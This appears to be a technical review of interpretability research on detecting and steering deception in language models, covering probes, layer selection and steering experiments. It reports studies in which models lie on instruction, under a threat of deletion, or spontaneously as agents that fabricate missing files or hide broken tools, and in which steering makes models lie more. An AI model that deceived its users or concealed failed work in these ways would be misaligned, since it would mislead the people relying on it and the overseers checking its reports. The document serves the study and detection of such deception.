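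If the researcher trains a new probe on the lying runs at each layer, every probe separates true from false statements perfectly, because each one learns a new direction. The accuracy curve is therefore flat and doesn't show the rotation. But a probe trained on the honest runs and tested on the lying runs is always right at the early layer, at chance at the middle one, and always wrong at the late one.

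At the late layer, the first number is positive for a true statement in an honest run and for a false statement in a lying run, and in both cases the model is about to answer "True". So the direction that tracked the truth of the statement early on may now track the coming answer. Jayabahu's probe, trained only on honest runs of the access-flag game, fits this pattern, since it ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards at the final layer.

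The same ambiguity affects the probes of Long and colleagues. They conclude that the model retains its knowledge of the facts under a deceptive instruction and that later layers change the answer. But under that instruction, the label their probes predicted was always the reverse of the truth. A probe that predicts the reverse predicts the truth equally well once its sign is swapped, so high accuracy cannot show which one the layer represents. Comparing the probes' directions between honest and deceptive runs, as Yang and colleagues did, can show a reversal that accuracy alone would not.

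Yang and colleagues measured the size of the rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. Over 148 prompts that asked for lies, the drop averaged 1.447 out of a possible 2. They shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times to see how large a drop would arise by chance, and the observed drop was significant ($p < 10^{-4}$).

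This measure should be compared with shuffled labels because the largest of many differences can be sizeable even when the directions are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues also describe rotation when a prompt tells the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion. The average drop was 1.162, but shuffled labels often produced drops at least as large ($p = 0.632$). Hallucinated answers, which they included as a case where no rotation should occur, had a smaller average drop (0.881), but it was significant. The size of the drop is therefore a poor basis for comparing tasks.

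The drop was also larger when the model actually lied. It averaged 1.448 where the model followed the instruction to lie and 1.030 where it told the truth anyway, though the second figure comes from only six prompts. The rotation was noisier in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which often failed to lie on request. Yang and colleagues also found rotation in the sales scenarios, where the model had not been told to lie. But reporting left and right from another person's viewpoint produced almost as large a drop as lying did.

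### What a plateau hides

In *Probing and Steering*, the difference-of-means probe for honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000. The rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest score, which was layer 12.

The differences behind that choice are tiny. The training data contained about 245 pairs, so each of the five test parts held about 49 honest and 49 deceptive examples, which gives roughly 2,400 comparisons between an honest example and a deceptive one. An AUROC of 0.996 means the probe ranked about 10 of these the wrong way round. A single deceptive example that scored below 10 honest ones could account for all of those errors. A different sample of facts could easily have made layer 15 or 18 the "best" layer.

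A plateau is expected in the residual stream because probes at layers 12 to 20 can usually still read what a component wrote at layer 11, even if those layers don't use it. The layer where the curve first rises is more informative than any layer on the plateau, but it only marks where the information becomes easy for a linear probe to read at the chosen tokens.

The plateau also covers layers where the rotation takes place. Yang and colleagues studied the same model and found that the rotation begins around layer 9 and continues through the middle layers. They used different prompts and token positions, so the layers in the two results can't be matched exactly. Still, a probe for the instruction can score almost perfectly at each of these layers while the model's representation of the truth reverses.

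Layers that score equally well on the training data may differ on harder data. At layer 12, the best probe scored 0.992 on new scenarios in which, as in training, only the system prompt differed between the honest and deceptive versions. On role-plays where the replies differed instead, the best score was 0.706. It is unknown whether layer 18 would have done better, because only probes at layer 12 were tested on the new data. Plotting scores by layer on the harder data would help separate layers that tie on the training data.

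Comparisons between models need similar caution. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a relative depth of 28%, compared with 38% for layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This gap of 10 percentage points doesn't show that the larger model represents deception earlier, because it is much smaller than the plateau in the 8-billion-parameter model, which spans 28 points.

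### Control tasks

A probe may succeed at a layer because it has memorized the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

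$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorizing random tags, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison between layers is more relevant to localization. Probes on the first layer had higher accuracy, while those on the second had higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both the real task and the random tags.

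Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks in their 2026 survey, although earlier papers questioned how to interpret them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word a single fixed tag, even though words often have different parts of speech in different sentences, which makes the control an oddly simple task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

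To apply the idea to deception, a researcher needs to assign random labels to something that recurs across examples, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's data. They could label each system prompt or topic at random and check how well a probe learns the labels at each layer. If the probe learns them easily, the layer retains a lot of detail about wording or topic, and a high deception score there is less trustworthy.

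Even a highly selective probe may be detecting the wording of the prompts instead of deception, because the activations encode differences in wording that a probe can detect without memorization.

### How many directions carry the signal

A probe gives one direction per layer, but there may be others that work almost as well. Iterative nullspace projection looks for them by training a probe, removing its direction from every activation, and training a new probe on what is left. For a probe with weights $w$, the removal step is

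$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$$

After this step, the old direction contains no variation that a new probe could use. The procedure stops when accuracy falls to chance.

Using this method, Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model. These directions need not be separate concepts of deception. If many entries of the activation vector each carry a noisy copy of the same signal, removing one combination of entries leaves enough of the signal to train another probe. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, with more room for such copies. Some directions may also reflect other differences between the two sets of arguments, such as their vocabulary.

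*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and compared the results with those for shuffled labels. Within each domain, no dimensions formed a significant linear subspace. A single dimension gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and the probes in this work scored at least 0.998 on clean data. The score for one dimension is much lower, presumably because that dimension was chosen in a more restrictive way. A trained probe can combine weak evidence from thousands of entries, while a dimension chosen because it explains a lot of variation may contain only a little of that evidence.

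The two findings are compatible if the signal is spread thinly across many dimensions. No single dimension would then stand out clearly from chance, but the signal would remain detectable after many directions had been removed one by one. The signal that carries over between datasets may occupy fewer dimensions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reduced the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a small subset of their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. On three unfamiliar deception datasets, probes restricted to this subset did nearly as well as probes trained directly on those datasets.

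When the signal is spread out, finding a component that writes along one probe's direction is weak evidence that it is the main source, since other components may write the same information along other directions. Choosing a different layer may not help either. *Pressure-Testing* found that probes failed to transfer between domains because the directions differed, and ruled out a layer mismatch as the cause. Changes in writing style also made the probes fail, but adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to 0.979–0.983 on unseen styles.

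## Choosing the layers to intervene on

The layers where a probe reads deception-related information best may be poor places to steer. At layer $l$ and token position $t$, the steering update is

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \alpha\,v_l$$

with direction $v_l$ and strength $\alpha$. To use it, a researcher has to decide how many layers to steer, whether each layer gets its own direction, how hard to push, and at which tokens.

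### Layers, directions, strength and tokens

A steering block is a range of neighbouring layers at which a researcher adds vectors to the residual stream. The stream carries every addition forward, so adding similar vectors at layers 11 to 15 produces roughly five times the total change of adding one at a single layer. A block may therefore work better than any of its layers alone just because the intervention is stronger.

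Using one vector for the whole block assumes that the behaviour has the same direction at every layer. That is doubtful for lying, because the truth direction rotates across the middle layers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio avoided this assumption by fitting a separate direction at each layer of the block.

The strength of an intervention depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of the vector. Wang and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 and used $\alpha = 15$, while Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, kept the full difference between two averages and used $\alpha = 2$. These two values alone don't show which intervention was stronger. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that $\alpha = 1$ covers the gap between the average honest and average deceptive activations, which makes strengths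 easier to compare across layers.

How to interpret a successful intervention depends on which tokens were steered. When Bajwa and Poesio had the model write replies, they steered every token of the prompt and the reply, which can change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. Li and colleagues steered only the newest token at each step.

### Choosing from probe scores

The simplest rule is to steer where the probe is most accurate. This requires no extra work once the probes exist, and the direction should be cleanest where the two conditions are easiest to separate. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, applies this rule to attention heads, steering those whose probes are most accurate on validation data. However, probe accuracy doesn't measure whether the layer influences the answer.

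Wang and colleagues chose a range of layers where a classifier's scores were high and steady. Their model, QwQ-32B, has 64 layers and writes out its reasoning before it answers. They recorded activations for 400 statements under a threat of deletion and under a neutral prompt, then took the first principal component of the differences as the direction at each layer. The classifier based on this direction performed poorly in the early layers and became steadier after layer 38. They stopped before layer 56 because earlier work suggested that the last layers specialize in producing output tokens. That left layers 39 to 55, a relative depth of 61% to 86%.

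They tested this range with a prompt that told the model it could choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied without steering, but with steering it lied in 40% of cases and broke the response rules in 8%. They report no other range for comparison, so the result shows that steering these layers can make the model lie, but not that the rule found the best layers.

The steering range is also too wide to reveal much about the mechanism, because it covers parts of three stages. Until layer 43 or 44, the activations separated mainly by prompt. True and false statements then separated until layer 51 or 52, and under the threat they began to merge again in the final layers. In one steered run, the model's written reasoning reached the honest answer, that a bat is a mammal, but the model then replied "No". Steering can evidently change the answer without changing the conclusion of the written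 reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not pinpoint the components that encode deception and task semantics.

Another option is to steer at the layers where probe accuracy rises fastest. Suppose accuracy in six successive layers is 60%, 62%, 75%, 88%, 91% and 90% (invented values). Under this rule we would steer at the third and fourth layers, whereas under the highest-accuracy rule we would steer at the fifth. Choi and Weber argue that the residual stream has just received a lot of relevant information at the layers where accuracy rises fastest.

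They applied the rule to LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, using probes that distinguish anger from joy. They chose the three layers, out of 80, with the largest increases rather than one, because a single layer could rank first by chance, depending on how the data was split. The model then wrote sentences while being steered, and three people rated their emotional tone from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.29 with steering towards joy and 1.08 with steering towards anger.

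This is good evidence that steering at those layers affects emotional tone, but much weaker evidence for the selection rule, because Choi and Weber did not systematically compare the three layers with others. The rule is also sensitive to noise because each increase is the difference between two uncertain accuracies. If one layer's accuracy is underestimated by chance, the increase at the next layer looks larger than it is. Whether the rule works for deception is unknown.

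### Measuring the effect at each layer

A researcher can intervene at each layer and choose the layers with the largest effect. This takes more computation than inferring influence from probe scores, but it tests influence directly, provided that the measure of effect is a good one. Ablation results can also suggest a range, such as layers 10 to 15, which Huan and colleagues chose.

Bajwa and Poesio used the normalised indirect effect, or NIE. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two worked examples, then a transcript, and asked whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. They recorded the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO" as the next token:

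$$PD = P(\text{YES}) - P(\text{NO})$$

Let $PD^-$ be the average for honest transcripts, $PD^+$ the average for deceptive ones, and $PD^-_*$ the average for honest transcripts with steering. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect on average, and an NIE of 1 means that it raised the average $PD$ of honest transcripts to that of deceptive ones. For example, if $PD$ averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest average to −0.2, the NIE is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

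They steered one layer at a time at $\alpha = 1$, using honest transcripts from the training data. They then summed the NIE over every group of five neighbouring layers and chose the group with the highest total. They chose the detection layer, where the probe reads, separately by comparing AUROC. They repeated the procedure for high-stakes awareness (whether the model recognizes that a situation could have serious consequences) and for sycophancy (whether it agrees with a user's false belief).

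| Behaviour | Detection layer | AUROC at that layer | Steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For high-stakes awareness and sycophancy, the detection layer, where the probe reads best, comes ten and nine layers, respectively, after the end of the steering block, so steering there would have missed the block. Steering can work before information becomes readable because later layers process whatever the researcher adds.

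The overlap for deception is less informative than it looks. The AUROC stays nearly as high up to layer 20, so with slightly different data, the detection layer could have been several layers after the block for deception too.

Bajwa and Poesio's method of measuring the NIE may favour early layers. They steered only the transcript tokens but read the answer at the end of the prompt, so steering can affect the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry its effect to that final position. Steering at layer 20 leaves fewer layers in which this can happen. When the model writes a reply with every token steered, the added vector is already present at the position that produces the next word, so a later block could work better.

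Adding up single-layer effects also only approximates the effect of steering several layers together. Steering five layers may have less effect than the sum if they all influence the same later components, or it may push the activations too far because the additions accumulate.

The size of an NIE is also hard to compare across behaviours, because its denominator is the gap between the two kinds of transcript, and dividing by a small gap makes a moderate change in probability look large. For high-stakes awareness on familiar data, the NIE ranged from −4.30 at $\alpha = -2$ to 1.57 at $\alpha = 2$, a spread of 5.87. Since $PD$ can only range from −1 to 1, the gap was at most 2 / 5.87, or about 0.34.

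### Why judged deception stayed nearly flat

Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether steering made the model's own replies more deceptive, using role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. At each steering strength, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies for deception and coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. The results for the difference-of-means direction follow.

| Strength $\alpha$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
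|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Judged deception | 7.96 | 6.46 | 6.71 | 7.12 | 6.71 |
| Judged coherence | 2.96 | 5.71 | 6.25 | 6.83 | 4.12 |

At $\alpha = 2$, steering moved the model's own judgement of the transcripts about a third of the way from honest to deceptive, but its replies were exactly as deceptive as without steering. The highest deception score came from steering in the opposite direction, where the text was barely coherent.

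Bajwa and Poesio describe the NIE as a measure of the model's self-report, but the report is about a transcript, not the model's own intentions. Recognizing deception and producing it may depend on different processing. The direction came from pairs in which the same fact followed a description of the assistant as honest or deceptive. Adding the direction could make a transcript look as if a deceptive assistant wrote it, without making the model itself more likely to lie. Choosing the block by NIE worsens this problem because it selects the layers that most affect recognition.

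Other explanations are possible. The unsteered replies already scored 6.71 for deception, which left limited room for an increase, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In a second set of scenarios, the unsteered score was only 2.12, yet the same direction raised it to 2.92 at most, and the NIE again barely moved. The model may also partly recover from steering as it writes. With 24 replies per strength and a judge whose scores nobody had compared with human ratings, noise could also have hidden a small effect.

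The NIE and the judge's score sometimes agree. For high-stakes awareness, steering from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 2$ raised the judge's score from 4.08 to 7.54 on data like the training set. On real conversations, the NIE reached 1.34 but the judge's score rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

Layers 11 to 15 are therefore a weaker candidate for the source of lies than the sweep suggests. Steering at these layers has the largest effect on Llama's answer to "was this assistant deceptive?" To find the layers that affect lying, researchers should run the sweep on the model's own replies, even though generating and scoring them takes longer.

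### Trying a weak push first

The cost of a sweep grows quickly, because a direction that works at one strength may do nothing or cause damage at another. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested whether a weak push can forecast the effect of a stronger one. They used 3,000 factual and reasoning questions and measured how strongly the model preferred the desired answer $y^+$ over an alternative $y^-$:

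$$m(x) = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

For small values of $\alpha$, the change in this margin is roughly proportional to the strength:

$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\,\nabla_h m \cdot v$$

A weak intervention along the direction $v$ estimates the slope, $\nabla_h m \cdot v$, which indicates whether the answer is sensitive to that direction at that layer. This linear approximation may fail for stronger interventions, so its predictions need to be tested at those strengths.

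Jing and colleagues intervened at $\alpha = \pm 0.1$ and predicted the effects at ±0.25 and ±0.5. They also checked whether the interventions damaged answers to related questions or general abilities. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the responses to the weak interventions alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.793, whether a stronger intervention would have the intended effect. Adding all the other available information raised the AUROC only to 0.815.

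Measures of how well the activations separated the two answers were much less useful than the weak responses. On 500 questions, adding these measures to basic information about the question and method raised the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.678. Adding the weak responses raised it to 0.798. For damage to related knowledge, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.577, 0.568 and 0.840. These results are direct evidence against choosing a layer on probe-like scores alone when an intervention that takes little compute is available.

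The experiment covered only two layers in each model, so it is better evidence that weak trials can predict the effect at a given layer than that they can rank all the layers. It also measured answer probabilities, and when the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. A researcher studying deception could still steer weakly at every layer to choose a shortlist, then test those layers on full replies.

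### The best layer changes with the behaviour and the model

A layer that works for steering one behaviour won't necessarily work for another. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests. They tried three layers for each combination of model and behaviour. They measured failure as the share of cases in which the steered model still gave more probability to a next token that signalled the opposite behaviour, averaged over ten steering strengths.

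The method started with the difference-of-means direction and kept only the part along which small changes to the vector had the most stable effect on the output. The table gives the layer where this part failed least often, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Honest disagreement | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
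| Respectful replies | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Some of the variation in the best layer comes from which layers were tested. For honest disagreement, the candidates were layers 10, 14 and 16 in Llama but 19, 20 and 21 in Mistral, so the two models could not have shared a best layer. The comparison between Qwen and Llama is fairer for respectful replies and refusal, because the candidates in both models ran from layer 10 to layer 20 or 22. In Qwen, an early layer was best for respectful replies and a late layer was best for refusal, while Llama showed the reverse.

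Even at the best of three layers, Qwen's failure rate for refusal was 71%. The unmodified difference-of-means direction often did worse, and for three of the four behaviours it had the opposite of the intended effect at most layers. Researchers therefore have to check the sign and size of the effect at each layer. Azizi and colleagues recommend testing a few candidate layers on a small validation set, which seems safer than copying a layer number from another experiment.

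### Steering every layer

Li and colleagues steered every layer of Qwen3-14B, so they did not have to choose a range. The model worked as an agent on tasks it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. It could report the problem or hide it, perhaps by fabricating the file. Nobody asked it to deceive, so this tests spontaneous deception.

At each layer, they subtracted the average activation in deceptive runs from the average in honest ones. They did this separately within each of five task types, then averaged the results:

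$$v_l = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\left(\mu^{\text{honest}}_{c,l} - \mu^{\text{deceptive}}_{c,l}\right)$$

Comparing runs of the same task type prevents the direction from simply separating task types. The researchers steered only runs that a detector had flagged as likely to become deceptive.

The detector flagged 264 of 500 test runs. Of these, 216 would have been deceptive without steering. Steering made 121 of them (56%) honest and only 7 invalid. The other 48 would have been honest anyway, and steering made 13 of them deceptive. Across the test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 71.6%.

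This is a much larger change in behaviour than Bajwa and Poesio found, though the model, the tasks and the direction of steering all differ. Some of the 121 corrections may have come from disturbing the model rather than from pushing it towards honesty, since the same push also turned honest runs deceptive. Li and colleagues do not report results for a random direction of the same size, which would have helped separate the two effects.

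Steering every layer is reasonable when the goal is to change behaviour and the signal may be spread across the network. But if it works, we still don't know which layers mattered. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the intervention, leaving out one group of layers each time.

### Fine-tuning with a target layer

Training can also require a choice of layer. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) proposed self-other overlap fine-tuning, which trains a model to process statements about itself and about others in similar ways. The idea comes from research that links empathy to overlapping representations of self and others in the brain.

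The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether "you" or "Bob" wanted to steal an object and needed a room recommendation. They recorded the attention output at one layer for both prompts and trained the model to reduce the mean squared difference between the two. They tested the model on a scenario in which a burglar called Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him by pointing to the room with the cheap one.

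| Model | Target layer | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 20 | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 57 | 100% | 2.7% |

The method section names these layers without explaining the choice. The low rates after training don't show that deception is located there. A loss at layer 19 can only change weights at or below that layer, because later weights don't affect the activations it compares. The changes responsible for the result may therefore be in any layer up to 19.

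The difference between the two kinds of prompt, averaged over the MLP blocks, also shrank in Mistral and CalmeRys, but in Gemma it shrank in the attention layers instead. Training hardly helped Mistral in a treasure-hunt scenario, where it still answered deceptively 99.7% of the time. A model that learned to answer Bob as it would answer itself would pass the burglar test without becoming more honest in general. Mistral had not completely lost the distinction between itself and Bob, because it still answered every question correctly in a test of where Bob believed an object was.

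### Signs of a badly chosen range

Incoherent text is the easiest sign to spot. When Bajwa and Poesio steered towards sycophancy at $\alpha = 1$, the judge's sycophancy score rose from 1.08 to 9.71, but coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88. At $\alpha = 2$, both scores were 1.00. A judge may well score incoherent text as agreement, so the increase is poor evidence that the block controls sycophancy. Choi and Weber got only incoherent output when they steered a large fraction of the layers. Even with three layers, the sentences steered towards anger averaged 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognizable words were expletives. The cause may be excessive steering strength rather than the wrong layers, so it makes sense to reduce $\alpha$ before rejecting a range of layers.

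A range of layers is also suspect if random directions of the same length work about as well there as the learned direction. At layer 7 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best learned direction in Jing and colleagues' main experiment had the intended effect in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions, so any intervention of that size would produce most of the effect. In Qwen3.5-2B-Base, the same kind of direction reached 32.0% at layer 6, compared with 8.6% for random directions. Bajwa and Poesio do not report this control, so it is unclear how much of the NIE at layers 11 to 15 is specific to deception.

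Choosing layers on the test data makes the chosen range look better than it is. If steering has no effect at any of 32 layers, but the measured change at each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the largest of the 32 changes will average about 10 points. Wang and colleagues scored layers on the test set before choosing 39 to 55. Li and colleagues had no layers to choose, but their strength of 2 was the best in a sweep over the full test set, which can inflate a result in the same way. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers on training data. Jing and colleagues chose theirs on 500 of the 3,000 questions, and the main AUROCs changed by less than 0.01 when they removed those questions.

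## Why a readable or steerable layer need not be the source

Suppose a transformer has 32 layers and no normalization. When the model lies about Australia's capital, a head in layer 5 adds $3u$ to the residual stream at the last position, where $u$ is a direction of length 1. In honest runs, the head adds nothing along $u$. In layer 20, an MLP responds to $u$ by adding a vector that favours "Sydney", which gets longer as the stream contains more of $u$. No other component reads or writes along $u$.

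In a lying run, the amount of $u$ in the stream after layer $l$ is

$$u^\top h^{(l)} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l < 5 \\ 3 & \text{if } l \geq 5 \end{cases}$$

A researcher can train a probe after each layer, and can also try subtracting $3u$ after one layer at a time.

| After layer | Amount of $u$ when lying | Does a probe detect the lie? | Does subtracting $3u$ prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
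| 1 to 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 5 to 19 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 to 32 | 3 | Yes | No |

Subtracting $3u$ after layer 2 works even though the signal doesn't exist yet. The amount of $u$ falls to −3 and the head in layer 5 brings it back to 0, so the MLP block doesn't respond. Subtracting it after layer 20 doesn't work because the vector favouring Sydney is already in the stream.

Reading and steering both work after each layer from 5 to 19. A researcher who chose that range would include 14 layers that have no part in the lie and miss the MLP block that produces the false answer.

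Both errors arise because the residual stream carries forward whatever a component or the researcher adds to it. Adding $3u$ to the stream after layer 12 of an honest run makes the model lie, even though the head in layer 5 wrote nothing and no component in layer 12 is involved.

A probe can also read something the model never uses. Suppose a head in layer 8 adds $2v$ in lying runs, where $v$ is orthogonal to $u$ and no component reads it. A probe can detect lies from $v$ alone, but subtracting $2v$ doesn't change the model's output. If the amount of $v$ varies less from run to run than the amount of $u$, logistic regression will rely mostly on $v$, and its direction might be $0.1u + 0.995v$. Removing $3u$ by steering along this direction requires subtracting 30 times the direction, which also shifts the residual stream by about 30 units along $v$, 15 times the amount the head adds. In a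 real model, such a large shift would probably disturb many other components.

Real transformers normalize the stream, and their components respond to many directions at once, so the boundaries are less sharp than in the toy model. The toy model shows only that these mismatches are possible, but researchers have found several in practice. Bajwa and Poesio's detection layers, for example, lie after the steering block. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes another case, in which an authority cue in the prompt influenced a model's answer. The influence was detectable even from the final answer, but repeated attempts found no stable, compact place to intervene on it.

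### Directions from a token where deception is barely readable

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a mismatch between token positions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed prompts, the model had to answer honestly, fabricate information or omit it. In the spontaneous prompts, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. For example, a model compiling a factory's safety logs knows that a guard failure injured a worker and that reporting it will bring heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the spontaneous replies were deceptive.

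Luikham trained probes at layers from 20 to 40, and layer 35 worked best. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on the response tokens of spontaneous runs scored 0.934 on new spontaneous runs and 0.980 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed runs scored at most 0.893 on spontaneous ones. But a probe trained and tested on the last prompt token of spontaneous runs scored only 0.530, and at most 0.575 at other layers.

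To steer the model, Luikham normalized the difference-of-means directions from both positions and added them at layers 19 to 32. The table gives the judge's average scores (0 to 100) for the spontaneous prompts at strengths of +1 (towards deception) and −1 (away from it).

| Source of the direction | Fabrication, +1 | Omission, +1 | Omission, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
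| Spontaneous, last prompt token | 45.9 | 87.8 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous, response tokens | 40.8 | 77.8 | 55.2 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | 84.8 | 75.5 | 17.4 |
| Instructed, response tokens | 41.0 | 70.6 | 26.3 |
| Six random directions | 3.9 to 7.3 | 37.1 to 51.7 | 44.7 to 59.9 |

In every column, the direction taken from the last prompt token had a larger effect than the one taken from the response tokens in the same setting. The contrast was sharpest in the last column. Deception was easy to read at the response tokens of spontaneous runs, but subtracting the direction taken from those tokens did not reduce omission. Subtracting the direction taken from the last prompt token, where probes performed close to chance, reduced omission from 49.7 to 14.0.

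One explanation is that the model has not yet settled on a reply at the last prompt token. Every spontaneous prompt contains an incentive to deceive, but the model may only begin to deceive as it writes. The transfer results fit this account. The probe that scored 0.893 on the response tokens of spontaneous runs was trained on the last prompt token of instructed runs, where the prompt has already determined whether the reply should be deceptive. What the probe detects therefore seems to be present before an instructed reply begins, but to appear in spontaneous runs only once the reply is under way. However, differences in wording between the honest and deceptive replies could also help a probe at the response tokens.

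Luikham added the direction at every token, including the response tokens, so the steering could act after the last prompt token. This may explain why a direction taken at that token works so well even if the reply is still undecided there. The direction can also be meaningful when the scores of individual runs overlap almost completely. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, a balanced accuracy of 0.530 corresponds to averages only about 0.15 standard deviations apart. Averaging many runs can reveal such a small gap, and normalizing the direction removes information about the gap's size. The direction may reflect how tempting a scenario is, which would make deception more likely without determining it.

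Sampling many replies to the same prompt would test this explanation. If some were honest and others deceptive, the prompt alone would not determine whether a reply was deceptive. Luikham always took the most probable next token, so each prompt produced only one reply.

The cosine similarities also don't identify a single deception direction. At layer 35, the spontaneous and instructed directions from the response tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. At the last prompt token, the similarities were 0.052 and 0.008. Two nearly orthogonal directions could therefore shift the same behaviour in the same way. However, layer 35 is outside the steered range, and the similarities may be higher within it.

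The results with random directions show that an arbitrary push of this size does not make the model deceptive, but they are a weaker control for suppression. Among spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, steering with the instructed and spontaneous directions made 96.55% and 86.2% of the replies honest, while random directions made 35% honest on average. The random directions also disturbed the model less, raising its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 4.81 to at most 5.32. The directions from the last prompt token raised it to between 7.28 and 9.12. Some of the suppression may therefore come from general disruption of the model. Disruption is a poor explanation for the rise in fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8, however, because the judge still rated those replies 97 out of 100 for coherence.

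### Detecting a made-up place without refusing to describe it

When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, Gemma 2-2B-it often makes one up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model detects that such entities are fake. A linear probe separated 50 questions about fake entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about fake entities.

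The researchers built two detection directions. The first was the difference of means between fake and real entities. The second came from the unembedding matrix, where each row is the direction that promotes one token. They averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident openings such as "The". They built a controlling direction in the same way from words that begin refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", and words that begin compliant answers.

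The controlling direction was nearly perpendicular to both detection directions. Its cosine similarity was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with the one from the unembedding matrix and −0.06 with the one from activations. The direction from activations detected fake entities perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less often and pushed it towards inventing answers.

The figure of 0.12 needs some caution because the word lists behind the two directions overlap. Both directions promote "I" and count against "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. If every token's row had the same length and were orthogonal to the others, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a small but real alignment, because chance would give about 0.02 and the value stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. That consistency may come from using the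 same lists each time. The main finding still holds, since neither detection direction comes close to matching the controlling one.

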